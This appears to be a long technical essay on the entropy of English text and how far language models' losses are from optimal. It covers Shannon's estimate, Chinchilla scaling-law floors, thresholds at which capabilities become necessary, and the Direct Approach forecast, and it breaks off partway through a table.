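In 1951, Claude Shannon made the best-known early estimate of the entropy of English, using a guessing game. A person read part of a text and guessed the next character, trying again until the guess was right. Given only the number of guesses for each character, an identical guesser could reconstruct the text, so the entropy of those numbers is an upper bound on the entropy of the text. Shannon also derived a lower bound, but it assumes that the guesser tries the characters in order of their true probability, which a person can only approximate. His estimate was about 1 bit per character, compared with 4.8 bits if the 26 letters and the space were equally likely. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (De Giuli, 2026) gives 1.3 bits per character for English when the predictor sees roughly 100 characters of context.

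Shannon thought that more context than this would hardly help. Hilberg later argued that Shannon's data fit a different pattern, in which the entropy per character keeps falling in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of preceding characters. If that continued forever, each new character of a very long text would eventually carry almost no information.

Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, replaced Shannon's guessers with language models. They used three published models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and a fourth that they trained themselves. For each, they averaged the loss over 30,000 passages from a large collection of web pages and recorded how it changed with the amount of preceding text. With 100 characters of context, the losses lay within Shannon's bounds. At around 10,000 characters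 they were still falling, with no sign of levelling off, although much more slowly than the earlier data had suggested. The losses on Wikipedia articles also kept falling. Poems were harder to predict, and their loss seemed to level off.

The researchers also counted how often particular pairs of characters occurred a given distance apart. They found small correlations between characters thousands of places apart, which shows, independently of the models, that the text has long-range structure.

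These losses are upper bounds on the entropy, because a model's loss can't be lower than the entropy of the text it is predicting. There is no matching lower bound. Three of the four models had almost exactly the same loss beyond 1,000 characters, but this could easily be because they fail to capture the same patterns, rather than because they have reached the entropy. All four have the same basic design and are small by current standards, and larger models usually predict better.

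The results also mean that English has no single entropy per character, because the unbounded optimum is lower for predictors that can use more of the preceding text. A model that can read a whole book before predicting its last page has a lower optimum on that page than a model that can read only the previous paragraph. The first model could therefore have a lower loss than the second and still be further from its own optimum.

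Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, estimated the entropy of text from the way it divides into parts. They had a language model divide each of 925 Reddit stories into a few coherent parts, then divide each part in the same way, and so on down to single tokens or short phrases. A mathematical model that divides texts at random best matched the sizes of these parts when each division produced at most four parts. With that limit, the random divisions have an entropy of about 2.5 nats per token, which is close to the loss of 2.56 nats per token that Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had on the same stories.

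Llama's loss is an upper bound on the entropy of these stories, but we can't treat 2.5 as a lower bound, so we can't conclude that Llama could improve by at most about 0.06 nats. A text has at least as much entropy as its divisions, provided that the text determines them, so 2.5 would be a lower bound if real stories divided as unpredictably as the random model does. Zhong and colleagues showed only that the sizes of the parts have a similar distribution. The divisions in a real story may depend on one another, which would lower their entropy without changing how common each size is. Zhong and colleagues conclude only that the organisation of a text into parts may account for much of its entropy.

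To compare these figures with Shannon's, we need to know how many characters are in a token. A loss of 2.56 nats is 3.69 bits. Zhong and colleagues assume 3 to 4 characters per token, which gives between 0.92 and 1.23 bits per character. Scheibner and colleagues found 4 to 5 characters per token for their models and text, which would give between 0.74 and 0.92. Researchers comparing models that split text into different tokens often report bits per byte, since the number of bytes in a text doesn't depend on the model.

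### The gap to the fitted floor

The most widely used scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models at Google DeepMind, with up to about 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to training on a limited sample of text for a limited number of steps. As N and D grow without limit, both terms shrink to zero and leave E, the fitted estimate of the lowest possible loss.

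Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in one of the original charts, fitted the formula again and got noticeably different constants. They also found more precise values for the original constants in the 2022 paper's typesetting files.

| Constant | 2022, as published | 2022, unrounded | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|---|
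| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to design a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. On the published constants, the two terms above the floor are

406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 ≈ 0.083 and 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 0.163.

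The excess loss, measured from the fitted floor, is therefore about 0.25 nats per token. The same calculation works for a model with the size and data of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens:

| Model | 2022, as published | 2022, unrounded | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 405B's size and data | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

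The second row describes a model of Chinchilla's type with Llama's size and amount of data. It isn't a measurement of Llama itself, because Meta used different text, tokens and training methods. Still, the figures suggest that by this standard a large model isn't very far from optimal. Its perplexity would be 8 to 14 percent above the perplexity at the floor.

The refit is more trustworthy than the original fit. The original fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, as one of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed. The refit also agrees better with the rest of the 2022 paper. It implies that the best use of a computing budget is about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used to train Chinchilla, whereas their original constants imply about 70.

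The two values of E differ by 0.12 nats, though, which is about as large as the whole gap between E and the loss of a model of Llama's size. That model would have a loss of 1.812 under the unrounded 2022 constants, but under the refit no model of this type could get below 1.817, even with infinite size and data. So we can't tell from these two fits alone whether such a model could still improve by about a tenth of a nat or hardly at all.

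### How well the data determine the floor

The refit gives E a standard error of 0.03, which makes the floor seem well established. But that figure assumes that the formula is right, and quite different curves can go through nearly the same points. Here are two invented curves for loss as a function of computation, C:

| Computation | 1.7 + 0.60/C^0.15 | 1.8 + 0.50/C^0.195 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.300 | 2.300 |
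| 10 | 2.125 | 2.119 |
| 100 | 2.001 | 2.004 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.776 | 1.834 |
| No limit | 1.700 | 1.800 |

Between 1 and 100 units of computation, the curves differ by at most about 0.006 nats. The losses that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered from the chart are accurate only to about 0.01, so we couldn't tell the curves apart using data of that quality over this range. But their floors are 0.1 nats apart, and reaching a loss of 1.85 takes about 10,000 units on the first curve and 134,000 on the second.

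In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) found the same problem in real data. They took four sets of published training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data, and fitted the usual formula by the usual method. Then they searched for other constants that fitted at least as well and extended the curves to 300 times the largest amount of computation in the data. The curves gave estimates of the computation needed for a given loss that differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Some of this difference arose because the usual method doesn't find the best fit. But the estimates still differed by a factor of about 75 in an artificial example where they could prove that two fits were within 1 percent of the best possible one.

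A different formula could change the estimate of the lowest possible loss again. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, fitted Hoffmann's formula to the Chinchilla runs that used less computation, then used it to predict runs with up to 50 times as much computation as the largest run in the fit. The formula matched the fitted runs well but predicted the larger ones poorly. Their own formula, derived from a simplified model of training, did better at predicting new runs with up to 1,000 times the computation. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, kept most of Hoffmann's formula but raised the sum of the two shrinking terms to an additional power. In one test with few training runs to fit, this reduced the error of the predictions furthest from the fitted runs by more than 80 percent. With more runs to fit, it reduced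 that error by only about 6 percent.

These alternative formulas are more reliable for predicting the next model's loss than for estimating the lowest possible loss. A formula can very accurately predict the loss of a run with 1,000 times the computation and still be wrong about the loss with infinite computation, which no experiment can check.

### Whether the floor is the entropy of text

Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that E "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". Many later papers say the same, including *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fits a separate law to models that don't write strictly from left to right, and it too describes E as the entropy of the process that generated the data. If this were right, the fitted floor and the unbounded optimum would be the same, and a model within 0.1 nats of the floor would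 be nearly perfect in Yudkowsky's sense.

Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote the 2024 refit, had earlier relied on this interpretation in a method for forecasting AI progress. A commenter objected that E isn't necessarily related to the entropy of text. In the commenter's view, E is the loss that one architecture, trained in one way, would approach on one dataset, and other architectures would have other floors. The commenter added that loss varies from one kind of text to another, so a floor for random web pages may not apply to scientific papers.

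Barnett accepted this description but thought the objection wasn't devastating. If the range of possible models is large enough, he replied, the floor should equal the entropy, because we can define the entropy of a language as the limit of better and better approximations to it. He agreed that nothing guaranteed Hoffmann's models would converge on the entropy of English, and gave a reason to expect they wouldn't, since they could read only a limited amount of preceding text. Li and Maddison state a similar condition. They define the floor as the best loss a family of models can achieve, which is the lowest possible loss for any predictor only if the family can approximate every function.

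Barnett's condition may well hold for networks of unlimited size, since such a network could in principle store the password for every possible hash. But even then, the *fitted* floor would be too high. None of the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained could have made any progress on reversing hashes, so the loss on hashes was the same for the smallest model as for the largest. A floor estimated from these models therefore includes that loss, along with the loss on anything else that stayed equally unpredictable across the range of models, whether because of chance or difficulty.

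The commenter was therefore closer to the truth about what E measures, but may still have claimed too much. The architecture might start to improve on some difficult kind of text only at a size that nobody has tried, in which case its real limit would be below E. The experiment with missing cells shows how this could happen. The computation needed to infer the cells grew exponentially with their number, so a researcher who trained only small networks on rows with many missing cells could have concluded that much more of the final row was random than really was.

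The hardest abilities in Yudkowsky's argument are most likely to be counted in E in this way. If reversing hashes would lower the loss but none of the models used to fit the law can begin to do it, the law gives the same floor whether or not the text contains hashes that a perfect predictor could reverse. A small gap to the floor means that a model has learned most of what larger models of the kind already tested seem able to learn, but it is weak evidence about how much a perfect predictor would know.

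### What the supply of text allows

Models can't train on infinite data, because people have written only a finite amount of text. Even a network of unlimited size would then have some excess loss, which the formula gives as B/D^β. Estimates of how much usable text exists are uncertain, so the table shows what would remain with three different amounts:

| Training tokens | 2022, unrounded | 2024 refit |
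|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | 0.042 | 0.016 |
| 300 trillion | 0.031 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 trillion | 0.022 | 0.007 |

By this calculation, running out of text would keep a very large model about 0.01 to 0.04 nats above the fitted floor. For 15.6 trillion tokens, the term for limited text is 0.03 nats on the refit and 0.07 on the unrounded 2022 constants. On the refit, the term for limited size is 0.044 nats for a model of Llama's size, so extra parameters could lower its loss more than all the extra text in the table could.

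This is compatible with Cotton-Barratt's view that machine learning could never produce the ideal predictor from the text that exists, because he was talking about the unbounded optimum and the table measures the distance to the fitted floor. The text that could teach a model to predict a rare disease or an obscure author may not exist, and this wouldn't show up in B/D^β, which describes the average over common and rare material.

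The values in the table also depend on developers continuing to train the way Hoffmann and colleagues did. Developers could instead train on the same text several times, have models write additional text, or find a method that learns more from each page. Any of these could bring the loss below the values in the table, so those values aren't lower bounds on the loss that developers could reach.

People outside the companies can't do even this arithmetic for the leading closed models. The developers generally don't publish how many parameters these models have or how many tokens they trained on, and many models use only some of their parameters for each token, which makes it less clear what N should be. OpenAI did publish losses for 13 of its base models, but it measured them on its own private code, so nobody else can estimate that code's entropy or fit a floor for it.

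### How far from which optimum

By the standard of the fitted floor, Christiano's phrase "nowhere near" looks wrong for a large recent model, because an excess of roughly 0.1 nats per token is small beside a total loss of about 1.8 or 1.9. But how small it seems depends partly on the unit. On the refit, the excess for a model with Llama's size and data is about 75 nats over a page of 1,000 tokens. This means a predictor at the floor would typically give the page that someone wrote more than 10³² times the probability that this model gives it.

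We don't know the lowest loss attainable with a given computing budget, but when someone trains a better model with the same budget, we learn that the earlier model hadn't reached it. For example, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with as much computation as its earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but only about 300 billion training tokens. The 2022 and 2024 scaling laws imply that Chinchilla's loss was between 0.03 and 0.05 nats lower than Gopher's. Gopher's loss was therefore at least that far above the lowest attainable with its budget, and Chinchilla's may have been above it too.

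Despite this small difference in loss, Chinchilla answered 67.6 percent of questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, while Gopher answered 60.0 percent correctly. Hoffmann and colleagues considered MMLU a fairer comparison than the loss on standard collections of text, because Chinchilla's larger training set might have included some of those texts. If a few hundredths of a nat can accompany an improvement like this, a model 0.1 nats above the lowest possible loss could still improve a great deal in ways people would notice.

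The distance to the unbounded optimum is very uncertain. Entropy can't be negative, so a model with a loss of 1.9 nats is at most 1.9 nats above it. If Hilberg's pattern continues to very long texts, the distance could be most of the loss for a model given enough preceding text. If nearly all of the remaining loss is due to chance, the distance could be around 0.1 nats. No existing measurement rules out either possibility, because every reliable estimate of the entropy of English is an upper bound.

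Christiano was right about encrypted moves, large primes and hashes, on which no model is anywhere near the unbounded optimum. But such text is so rare that a model could fail on all of it and still have an average loss very close to that optimum. An average loss 0.1 nats above the optimum could come from slightly poor guesses about everyday phrasing or from complete failure on a few difficult tokens.

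## At what loss a capability becomes necessary

A model can have a low average loss and still fail completely on a few difficult tokens, but only if its average loss is above a certain threshold. The following derivation of that threshold is elementary and doesn't come from Yudkowsky or his critics.

Suppose that a capability matters on a share p of all tokens (here p is just a fraction, not the true distribution). Suppose also that every predictor without the capability has an average divergence of at least g nats on those tokens. A predictor's excess loss over the unbounded optimum is its divergence averaged over all tokens. Divergence is never negative, so a predictor can't make up for failures on some tokens by doing better than perfectly on others. Without the capability, its excess loss is therefore at least

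p × g.

Any predictor with an excess loss below p × g must have the capability, at least in part, so p × g is the capability's loss threshold. A predictor with an excess loss of e nats must have achieved at least a fraction 1 − e/(p × g) of the improvement that the capability allows. For example, a predictor at half the threshold must have achieved at least half of that improvement.

If g is the lowest divergence possible without the capability, a predictor above the threshold can lack it entirely. A predictor that lacks it and is only just above the threshold would have to be perfect on every other token, which no real model is. Even so, you couldn't tell from its average loss what was missing. A predictor could also do well on the relevant tokens by memorising the answers, so the test works only on text where memorisation doesn't help.

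### Three thresholds

A skill that matters on one token in a hundred and lowers the loss there by 1 nat has a threshold of 0.01 nats per token.

Factoring large numbers has a far lower threshold. Suppose that one token in a million belongs to a large prime that comes after its product, and that a predictor that can't factor loses 10 nats on each of these tokens. The threshold is then 0.00001 nats per token. Even this is too high, because the 225 nats for a hundred-digit prime come to only about 7 nats per token if each token holds three digits, and such tokens are surely rarer than one in a million.

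The third example comes from *The Scaling Hypothesis* (Gwern Branwen, 2020), an essay about GPT-3. Janelle ate some ice cream because "he" or "she" likes sweet things, and the model has to predict the pronoun. Any human reader would notice a wrong pronoun, but a model that guesses evenly between the two has a loss only 1 bit higher than one that always gets it right. Spread over the sentence's 73 characters, that is less than 0.02 bits per character. Most sentences don't contain such a pronoun, so the average over all text is lower still. If one token in 200 is such a pronoun, the threshold is about 0.0035 nats per token.

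| Capability | Share of tokens (invented) | Loss without it | Threshold in nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fairly common skill | 1 in 100 | 1 nat | 0.01 |
| Matching a pronoun to a name | 1 in 200 | 0.69 nats | 0.0035 |
| Factoring large numbers | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 nats | 0.00001 |

A model with the size and data of Llama 3.1 405B is about 0.1 nats above the fitted floor, and probably further above the unbounded optimum. Even 0.1 nats is 10 times the threshold for the common skill, nearly 30 times the one for pronouns and 10,000 times the one for factoring, so a model with that loss could lack any of these skills. The two estimates of the floor also differ by more than all three thresholds combined, so nobody could tell from the average loss whether a model had passed one of them.

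To have a threshold of 0.1, a capability would need to save 1 nat on every tenth token. Spelling and basic grammar may save that much, but few other abilities do. Getting much closer to the floor would take far more computation and data. If the 2024 refit of the scaling law held that far, a model would need about 200 trillion parameters and 2,300 trillion training tokens to come within 0.01 nats of the floor. Training it would take roughly 80,000 times the computation needed for a model of Llama's size and data, and probably more text than exists.

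### Abilities that no feasible network can have

Reversing a good hash function also has a threshold. But if no feasible network can do it, every feasible network has at least p × g of excess loss, whatever else it learns. None gets below the threshold, so the ability never becomes necessary at an attainable loss. The same goes for breaking the encryption in Christiano's version of rock-paper-scissors.

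The derivation fails if we measure excess loss against the attainable optimum, even though doing so would leave out impossible feats. The best attainable predictor has limited capacity, which it divides among many skills. Another predictor of the same size could lack one of those skills, use the capacity for something else, and beat the best predictor on other tokens. Those gains would partly offset its failures in the average, so its excess loss could be below p × g even though it lacked the skill. The threshold is therefore exact only when we measure from an optimum that real models can't reach and that nobody knows how to locate.

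### Are the last bits the deepest?

Gwern argued that "the last bits are deepest", meaning that the smallest reductions in loss may be the most important. A model that predicts text one character at a time starts with a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning how common each letter is brings this down to about 5 bits, and learning words and punctuation brings it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense. Gwern says these figures are only illustrative. The remaining mistakes include calling someone alive and then, ten sentences later, dead, or expecting ice cream in a freezer to melt. Each kind of mistake adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character, but avoiding them requires keeping track of events and understanding what causes what.

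Gwern compares this with human decisions. Almost everyone can pick up a mug or walk down a street without an accident, and people differ mainly in how they handle rare and unfamiliar choices. One bad decision among millions can put someone in prison, so a tiny improvement in the average decision can matter a great deal if it comes from avoiding a mistake like that.

This is a good reason not to dismiss a difference of a few thousandths of a nat, but it also explains why a low loss guarantees so little about a model's capabilities. Some of the last bits of loss also come from surnames, misprints and serial numbers rather than anything deep.

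Gwern saw this difficulty and listed several ways the argument could fail in practice. For example, learning to reason might require more text than exists, or a model might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. Gwern had never found the argument convincing in the abstract, and changed position because GPT-3 could do things that GPT-2 couldn't, in particular pick up a task from a few examples in its input.

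Gwern wrote that GPT-3 had roughly halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, and asked what a further reduction of about 30 percent would bring. However, the first figure is in bits and the second in nats. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, so the reduction was about a quarter. If anything, this correction helps Gwern's case, since the new abilities came with a smaller improvement in loss.

The blogger nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, accepted most of this reasoning. Loss would keep falling as developers used more computation and data, it might fall all the way to the entropy of text, and a model that understood every pattern in its training text would have a large fraction of all human abilities. But nostalgebraist doubted that models would become smarter fast enough to matter, and suggested that most of the important abilities may lie in "the very last tiny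 sliver of loss" above the entropy, where the differences are too small to distinguish from sampling noise. The figures for prime lists show that differences can be this small. If two models' losses on the same token typically differ by half a nat, a test on 2.5 billion tokens still has a standard error of 0.00001 nats, as large as the whole threshold for factoring.

The derivation supports nostalgebraist's view of what loss can guarantee. A model is guaranteed to have an ability only when its loss falls within the sliver just above optimal loss, but it may learn the ability long before then.

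### How the forecast of no new abilities fared

Nostalgebraist also forecast that larger models would be very useful and make fewer mistakes, but wouldn't be smart in any way that GPT-2 wasn't. One argument was that the scoring rule penalises the worst predictions most, so training improves a model's weakest areas first. On this argument, a small model should already be passable at almost everything, and scaling should make it gradually more reliable.

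This forecast has turned out badly. Before publishing the draft in November 2021, nostalgebraist added notes saying that some of it no longer seemed right. GPT-3's arithmetic was already an exception to gradual improvement. In early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied, often difficult tasks, models suddenly became able to do two of the tasks at around 100 billion parameters. Today's models write working software and solve hard mathematical problems, neither of which GPT-2 could do. Much of this comes from reinforcement learning and from letting models write out their reasoning, so it isn't a clean test of what scaling alone would do. But later experiments showed that base models also stay at chance on some tests until their loss is low enough.

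Nostalgebraist's warning about measurement has held up better. An ability that seems to appear at a certain size may have been there earlier in a weaker form, or in one that was harder to bring out. When OpenAI tested GPT-3 by putting examples in its input, it did about as well on most tasks as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each task. The smaller model could already do much of what seemed new in GPT-3. Nostalgebraist also gave GPT-2 models a list of American presidents and checked their predictions for each next name. Even when a small model's first choice was wrong, the right name was often among its ten most likely.

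### Abilities that models have before they need them

We can test the threshold on abilities that models plainly have. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum stated just before it, and a model that can't add loses 5 nats on that token. The threshold for addition is then 0.0005 nats per token. For code, suppose 5 percent of tokens belong to programs, and understanding what a program does saves 0.2 nats on each of them, beyond what a model gains from knowing the syntax and common phrases. The threshold for understanding code is then 0.01 nats per token.

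A model could therefore have a loss only 0.1 nats above the unbounded optimum and still be unable to add or understand a program. Real models can do both. If we assumed that a model lacked every ability its loss didn't require, we would wrongly conclude that it lacked nearly all the abilities that make it useful.

A model's distance from optimal loss also gives us no reason to say that it lacks abilities beyond those of the people who wrote the text. To estimate when an ability will appear, we need to know what training favours as loss falls.

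### What decides the order of learning

Under Kulveit's principle of cognitive economy, a network should first learn whatever lowers its average loss most relative to the capacity and training required. The reduction is again p × g, but here we compare it with the reductions the network could get by learning other things, rather than with its total excess loss. The network can therefore learn an ability early even if the ability's threshold is tiny.

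Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, developed a simple version of this idea. They assume that predicting text depends on a very long list of separate skills and facts, which they call quanta. A network has either learned a quantum or it hasn't, and it learns the most useful ones first. If the kth quantum matters on a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(α+1), and every quantum reduces the loss by the same number of nats where it matters, then a network that has learned the first n has an excess loss proportional to 1/n^α. The loss therefore falls along a smooth power law, as in the usual scaling laws, even though the network learns each quantum abruptly.

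Michaud and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. In each one, the network had to work out whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contained an odd number of 1s. The network learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. The loss on any one subtask stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, but the average loss over all 500 fell smoothly.

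The theory also lets us compare the loss at which a network learns a quantum with the loss at which the quantum becomes necessary. Let c be the number of nats that each quantum saves, and Z the constant that makes the shares add up to 1. For the nth quantum,

threshold = c/(Z × n^(α+1))

excess loss when learned ≈ c/(Z × α × n^α).

When the network learns the nth quantum, its excess loss is n/α times that quantum's threshold, because the excess loss includes everything the network hasn't learned yet, while the threshold includes only one quantum. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent α of 0.083 for Pythia, a family of open language models. With that value, the network learns the thousandth quantum when its excess loss is about 12,000 times the threshold.

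Real language models fit the theory less closely. When Michaud and colleagues recorded Pythia models' losses on about 10 million tokens, a few tokens showed a sharp drop at one model size, but most improved gradually over several sizes. Most tokens may depend on many quanta, or learning may simply be gradual. The researchers called the existence of discrete units probably their riskiest assumption. They also sorted 10,000 well-predicted tokens into groups that seemed to depend on the same skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with the predicted −1.08. The uncertainty was at least 0.2, so this result is only weak support for the theory.

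### What later work changed

*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) extends the theory beyond frequency by letting tasks also differ in how many parameters and training examples they require. If a skill takes T examples to learn and matters on a share p of tokens, the training text must contain at least T/p tokens. For instance, a skill that matters on one token in a million and takes 10,000 examples requires 10 billion tokens. The extended theory also allows for tasks that a given architecture can't perform and so will never learn, however common they are.

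Repeating the training text doesn't solve the problem for rare skills. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) presents a version of the theory in which a model needs a minimum number of distinct examples to learn a skill, and repetition adds none. A model may therefore never find the overlooked pattern in the doctors' case histories if too few reports exist.

Skills also depend on one another. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the original theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates the effect of longer training. It proposes a "domino" model, in which the network begins to learn one skill as it finishes another. This model agrees better with published scaling laws, but it also disagrees with observation in some cases. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes other explanations of the order in which skills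 are learned, including one in which broad training supplies the prerequisites for a narrow skill. A rare ability could then come early because most of what it requires is useful elsewhere. That may be how a model learns to add long before addition has much effect on the average loss.

The best direct evidence about the order in which models learn capabilities comes from Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*. They made 53 simple tasks, such as copying a word or naming a country's capital, and 38 that combine simple ones, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals. They tested nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters at many points in training, recording when each first passed a fixed accuracy on each task. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Copying came first, and multistep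 arithmetic was among the last. Combined tasks mostly came after their components.

Liu and colleagues found this consistency only when they used a fixed accuracy threshold, such as 80 percent. It disappeared when they measured each model against its own best score. The tasks were also deliberately easy, and people can do all of them. The results make it plausible that base models learn other abilities in a predictable order too, but they don't show where in that order a model would learn abilities beyond those of the people who wrote its training text.

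It is less clear whether models learn in discrete steps. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for sudden improvements that the average loss hides. They tracked the loss on individual examples and split each change by the direction in which the network's parameters had moved. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated only the digit positions, but the new method also identified the skill of carrying. They found interpretable groups in English text too. However, *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) uses two measurable statistics of the text to predict how fast loss falls with more data, without assuming discrete skills. A smooth loss curve is therefore not evidence for or against learning in steps.

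### Abilities that appear at particular losses

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues looked for the losses at which models begin to do well on standard tests. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested them repeatedly during training. They also trained 28 smaller models on different amounts of text. All the models had the same basic design and token vocabulary.

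Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores on 12 tests, whatever their size and amount of training. On eight of the tests, including reading comprehension and general knowledge, scores rose steadily from the beginning as the loss fell. On the other four, models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. The four tests were MMLU, a similar set of exam questions in Chinese, and two sets of mathematical word problems, one in English and one in Chinese.

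A model can seem to improve suddenly when a test gives credit only for a completely right answer, because it may have been getting steadily closer without its score changing. Du and colleagues checked this for the exam questions by measuring the probability the model gave to the right choice, which also stayed flat until a loss of about 2.2. The multiple-choice format couldn't explain the delay either, since one of the reading tests used a similar format and its scores improved from the start. The researchers suggested that the exams and word problems were harder.

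The figure of 2.2 is the loss at which models of one design, trained on one mixture of text, began to have an ability, so it isn't a threshold in the sense derived above. A model trained on a mixture with no mathematics could have a lower loss and still fail the word problems. Du and colleagues warn that losses on different text, or with different tokens, aren't directly comparable, so we can't measure the distance from 2.2 to the Chinchilla floor of 1.7 or 1.8. They also don't assume that further abilities will appear in the same way at lower losses.

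Even the close match between loss and test scores may not hold more widely. Liu and colleagues cite several later studies to argue that average loss doesn't directly track performance on particular tasks. Both findings could be right, because Du and colleagues kept the text, tokens and design the same, which removes most of the reasons two models with equal losses would differ.

### Forecasting test scores from loss

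In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Lukas Finnveden tried to forecast how larger models would do. OpenAI had published test scores for eight models in the GPT-3 family. Finnveden plotted the scores against each model's loss, grouped the tests into 11 categories, and extended the trends with straight lines and S-shaped curves. Most categories improved at similar rates. The clearest exceptions were arithmetic and unscrambling words, where scores hardly moved at first and then rose quickly. Finnveden guessed that these were narrow tasks that become easy once a model has learned the trick.

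Finnveden forecast that nearly perfect scores would require at least 1,000 times GPT-3's computation, and that 100,000 to a million times as much would more likely than not be enough. In 2023, Finnveden switched to the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, which predicts faster progress, and added Google's PaLM-2 and OpenAI's GPT-4. Both models were close to the trend on average. GPT-4 did better than forecast on school science questions, worse on two tests of language understanding, and about as expected on a test of common sense.

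This is a fairly good result for a forecast based on much smaller models, but it isn't strong evidence about the relation between loss and ability. OpenAI had published GPT-4's scores on only four of the more than 20 tests, and those scores were already close to the maximum. It hadn't published a loss that Finnveden could use, so the forecast relied on an outside estimate of the computation used to train the model. The trend also worked best for the average over many tests. It was least useful for arithmetic and unscrambling, which models learned suddenly, and a new superhuman ability might well appear suddenly too.

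Finnveden pointed out in 2020 that none of these tests reaches the limits of human ability, so even perfect scores wouldn't be direct evidence of superhuman performance. The same is true of the tests that Du and colleagues used. We have reasonable evidence about the losses at which certain models learned to do things people can do, but we can't simply extend it to abilities that no person has.

### Why no single loss marks the start of superhuman computation

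Two models can have the same average loss and different abilities. Suppose the first model lacks the fairly common skill in the table, and so loses an extra 1 nat on one token in a hundred. The second has the skill, but its predictions on all the other tokens are worse by about 0.0101 nats each, so the two average losses are equal. If no human author has the skill, only the second model is superhuman in that respect.

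Superhuman abilities also differ enormously in how often they matter, how much they reduce the loss and how hard they are to learn. The average loss over all tokens combines their effects with those of grammar, names and chance, and we can't separate these effects using the average alone.

A better approach is to measure the loss only on text where a given ability matters. In a test that consists entirely of large primes printed after their products, p is 1, so the threshold for factoring rises from 0.00001 nats to 10. A few pages would then be enough to find out whether a model could factor the products.

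## The loss at which a model's text would pass as human

We can't infer a model's abilities directly from its average loss, but we might be able to use the loss to estimate how long the model could write before a reader noticed that the text wasn't human. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), of the AI research group Epoch, built a forecasting method on this idea, which Barnett named the Direct Approach. They wanted to estimate how much computation it would take to train a model that could do a demanding human job, such as scientific research. They assumed that a model can do the job once an expert can't tell its work from a human expert's, and they used the loss to estimate when that would happen.

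### How many tokens a judge needs

A model's *k-performance* is the average number of tokens, or other samples of its work, that a judge must see to tell reliably that a human expert didn't produce them. For example, suppose a grandmaster needs to see 250 chess moves to distinguish a model's play from a grandmaster's. Nearly all games are shorter than that, so the model probably plays at about grandmaster level or better.

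The calculation assumes an ideal judge who knows the exact probability that the human (p) and the model (q) would write each token. The judge starts with even odds and reads one token at a time. If the human is twice as likely as the model to write a token, reading it doubles the odds of a human author, which adds ln 2 (about 0.69 nats) of evidence. When the text is human, the average evidence per token is Σ p log (p/q). This is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which equals the model's excess loss over the unbounded optimum.

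Suppose the judge stops at 90 percent confidence. The odds are then 9 to 1 one way or the other, which takes ln 9, or about 2.20 nats, of evidence. The judge is wrong a tenth of the time, and in those cases the evidence points the wrong way. The average evidence in the right direction is therefore 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20, or about 1.76 nats. Dividing this by the evidence per token gives the average number of tokens. Because people are worse at this than an ideal judge, Barnett and Besiroglu multiply by a *slowdown factor*, s:

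tokens needed ≈ s × 1.76/d

where d is the divergence in nats per token. Tokens in a text depend on one another, so the derivation also assumes that the statistics of language stay the same throughout a text and that a long enough sample represents the whole.

With a gap of 0.13 nats, which the 2022 scaling law implies for a model with the size and data of Llama 3.1 405B, an ideal judge needs about 14 tokens. A judge who is 50 times slower needs about 680. We can also turn the formula round and ask how small the gap must be for a text of a given length to pass:

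| Length of text | Gap needed, ideal judge | Gap needed, judge 50 times slower |
|---|---|---|
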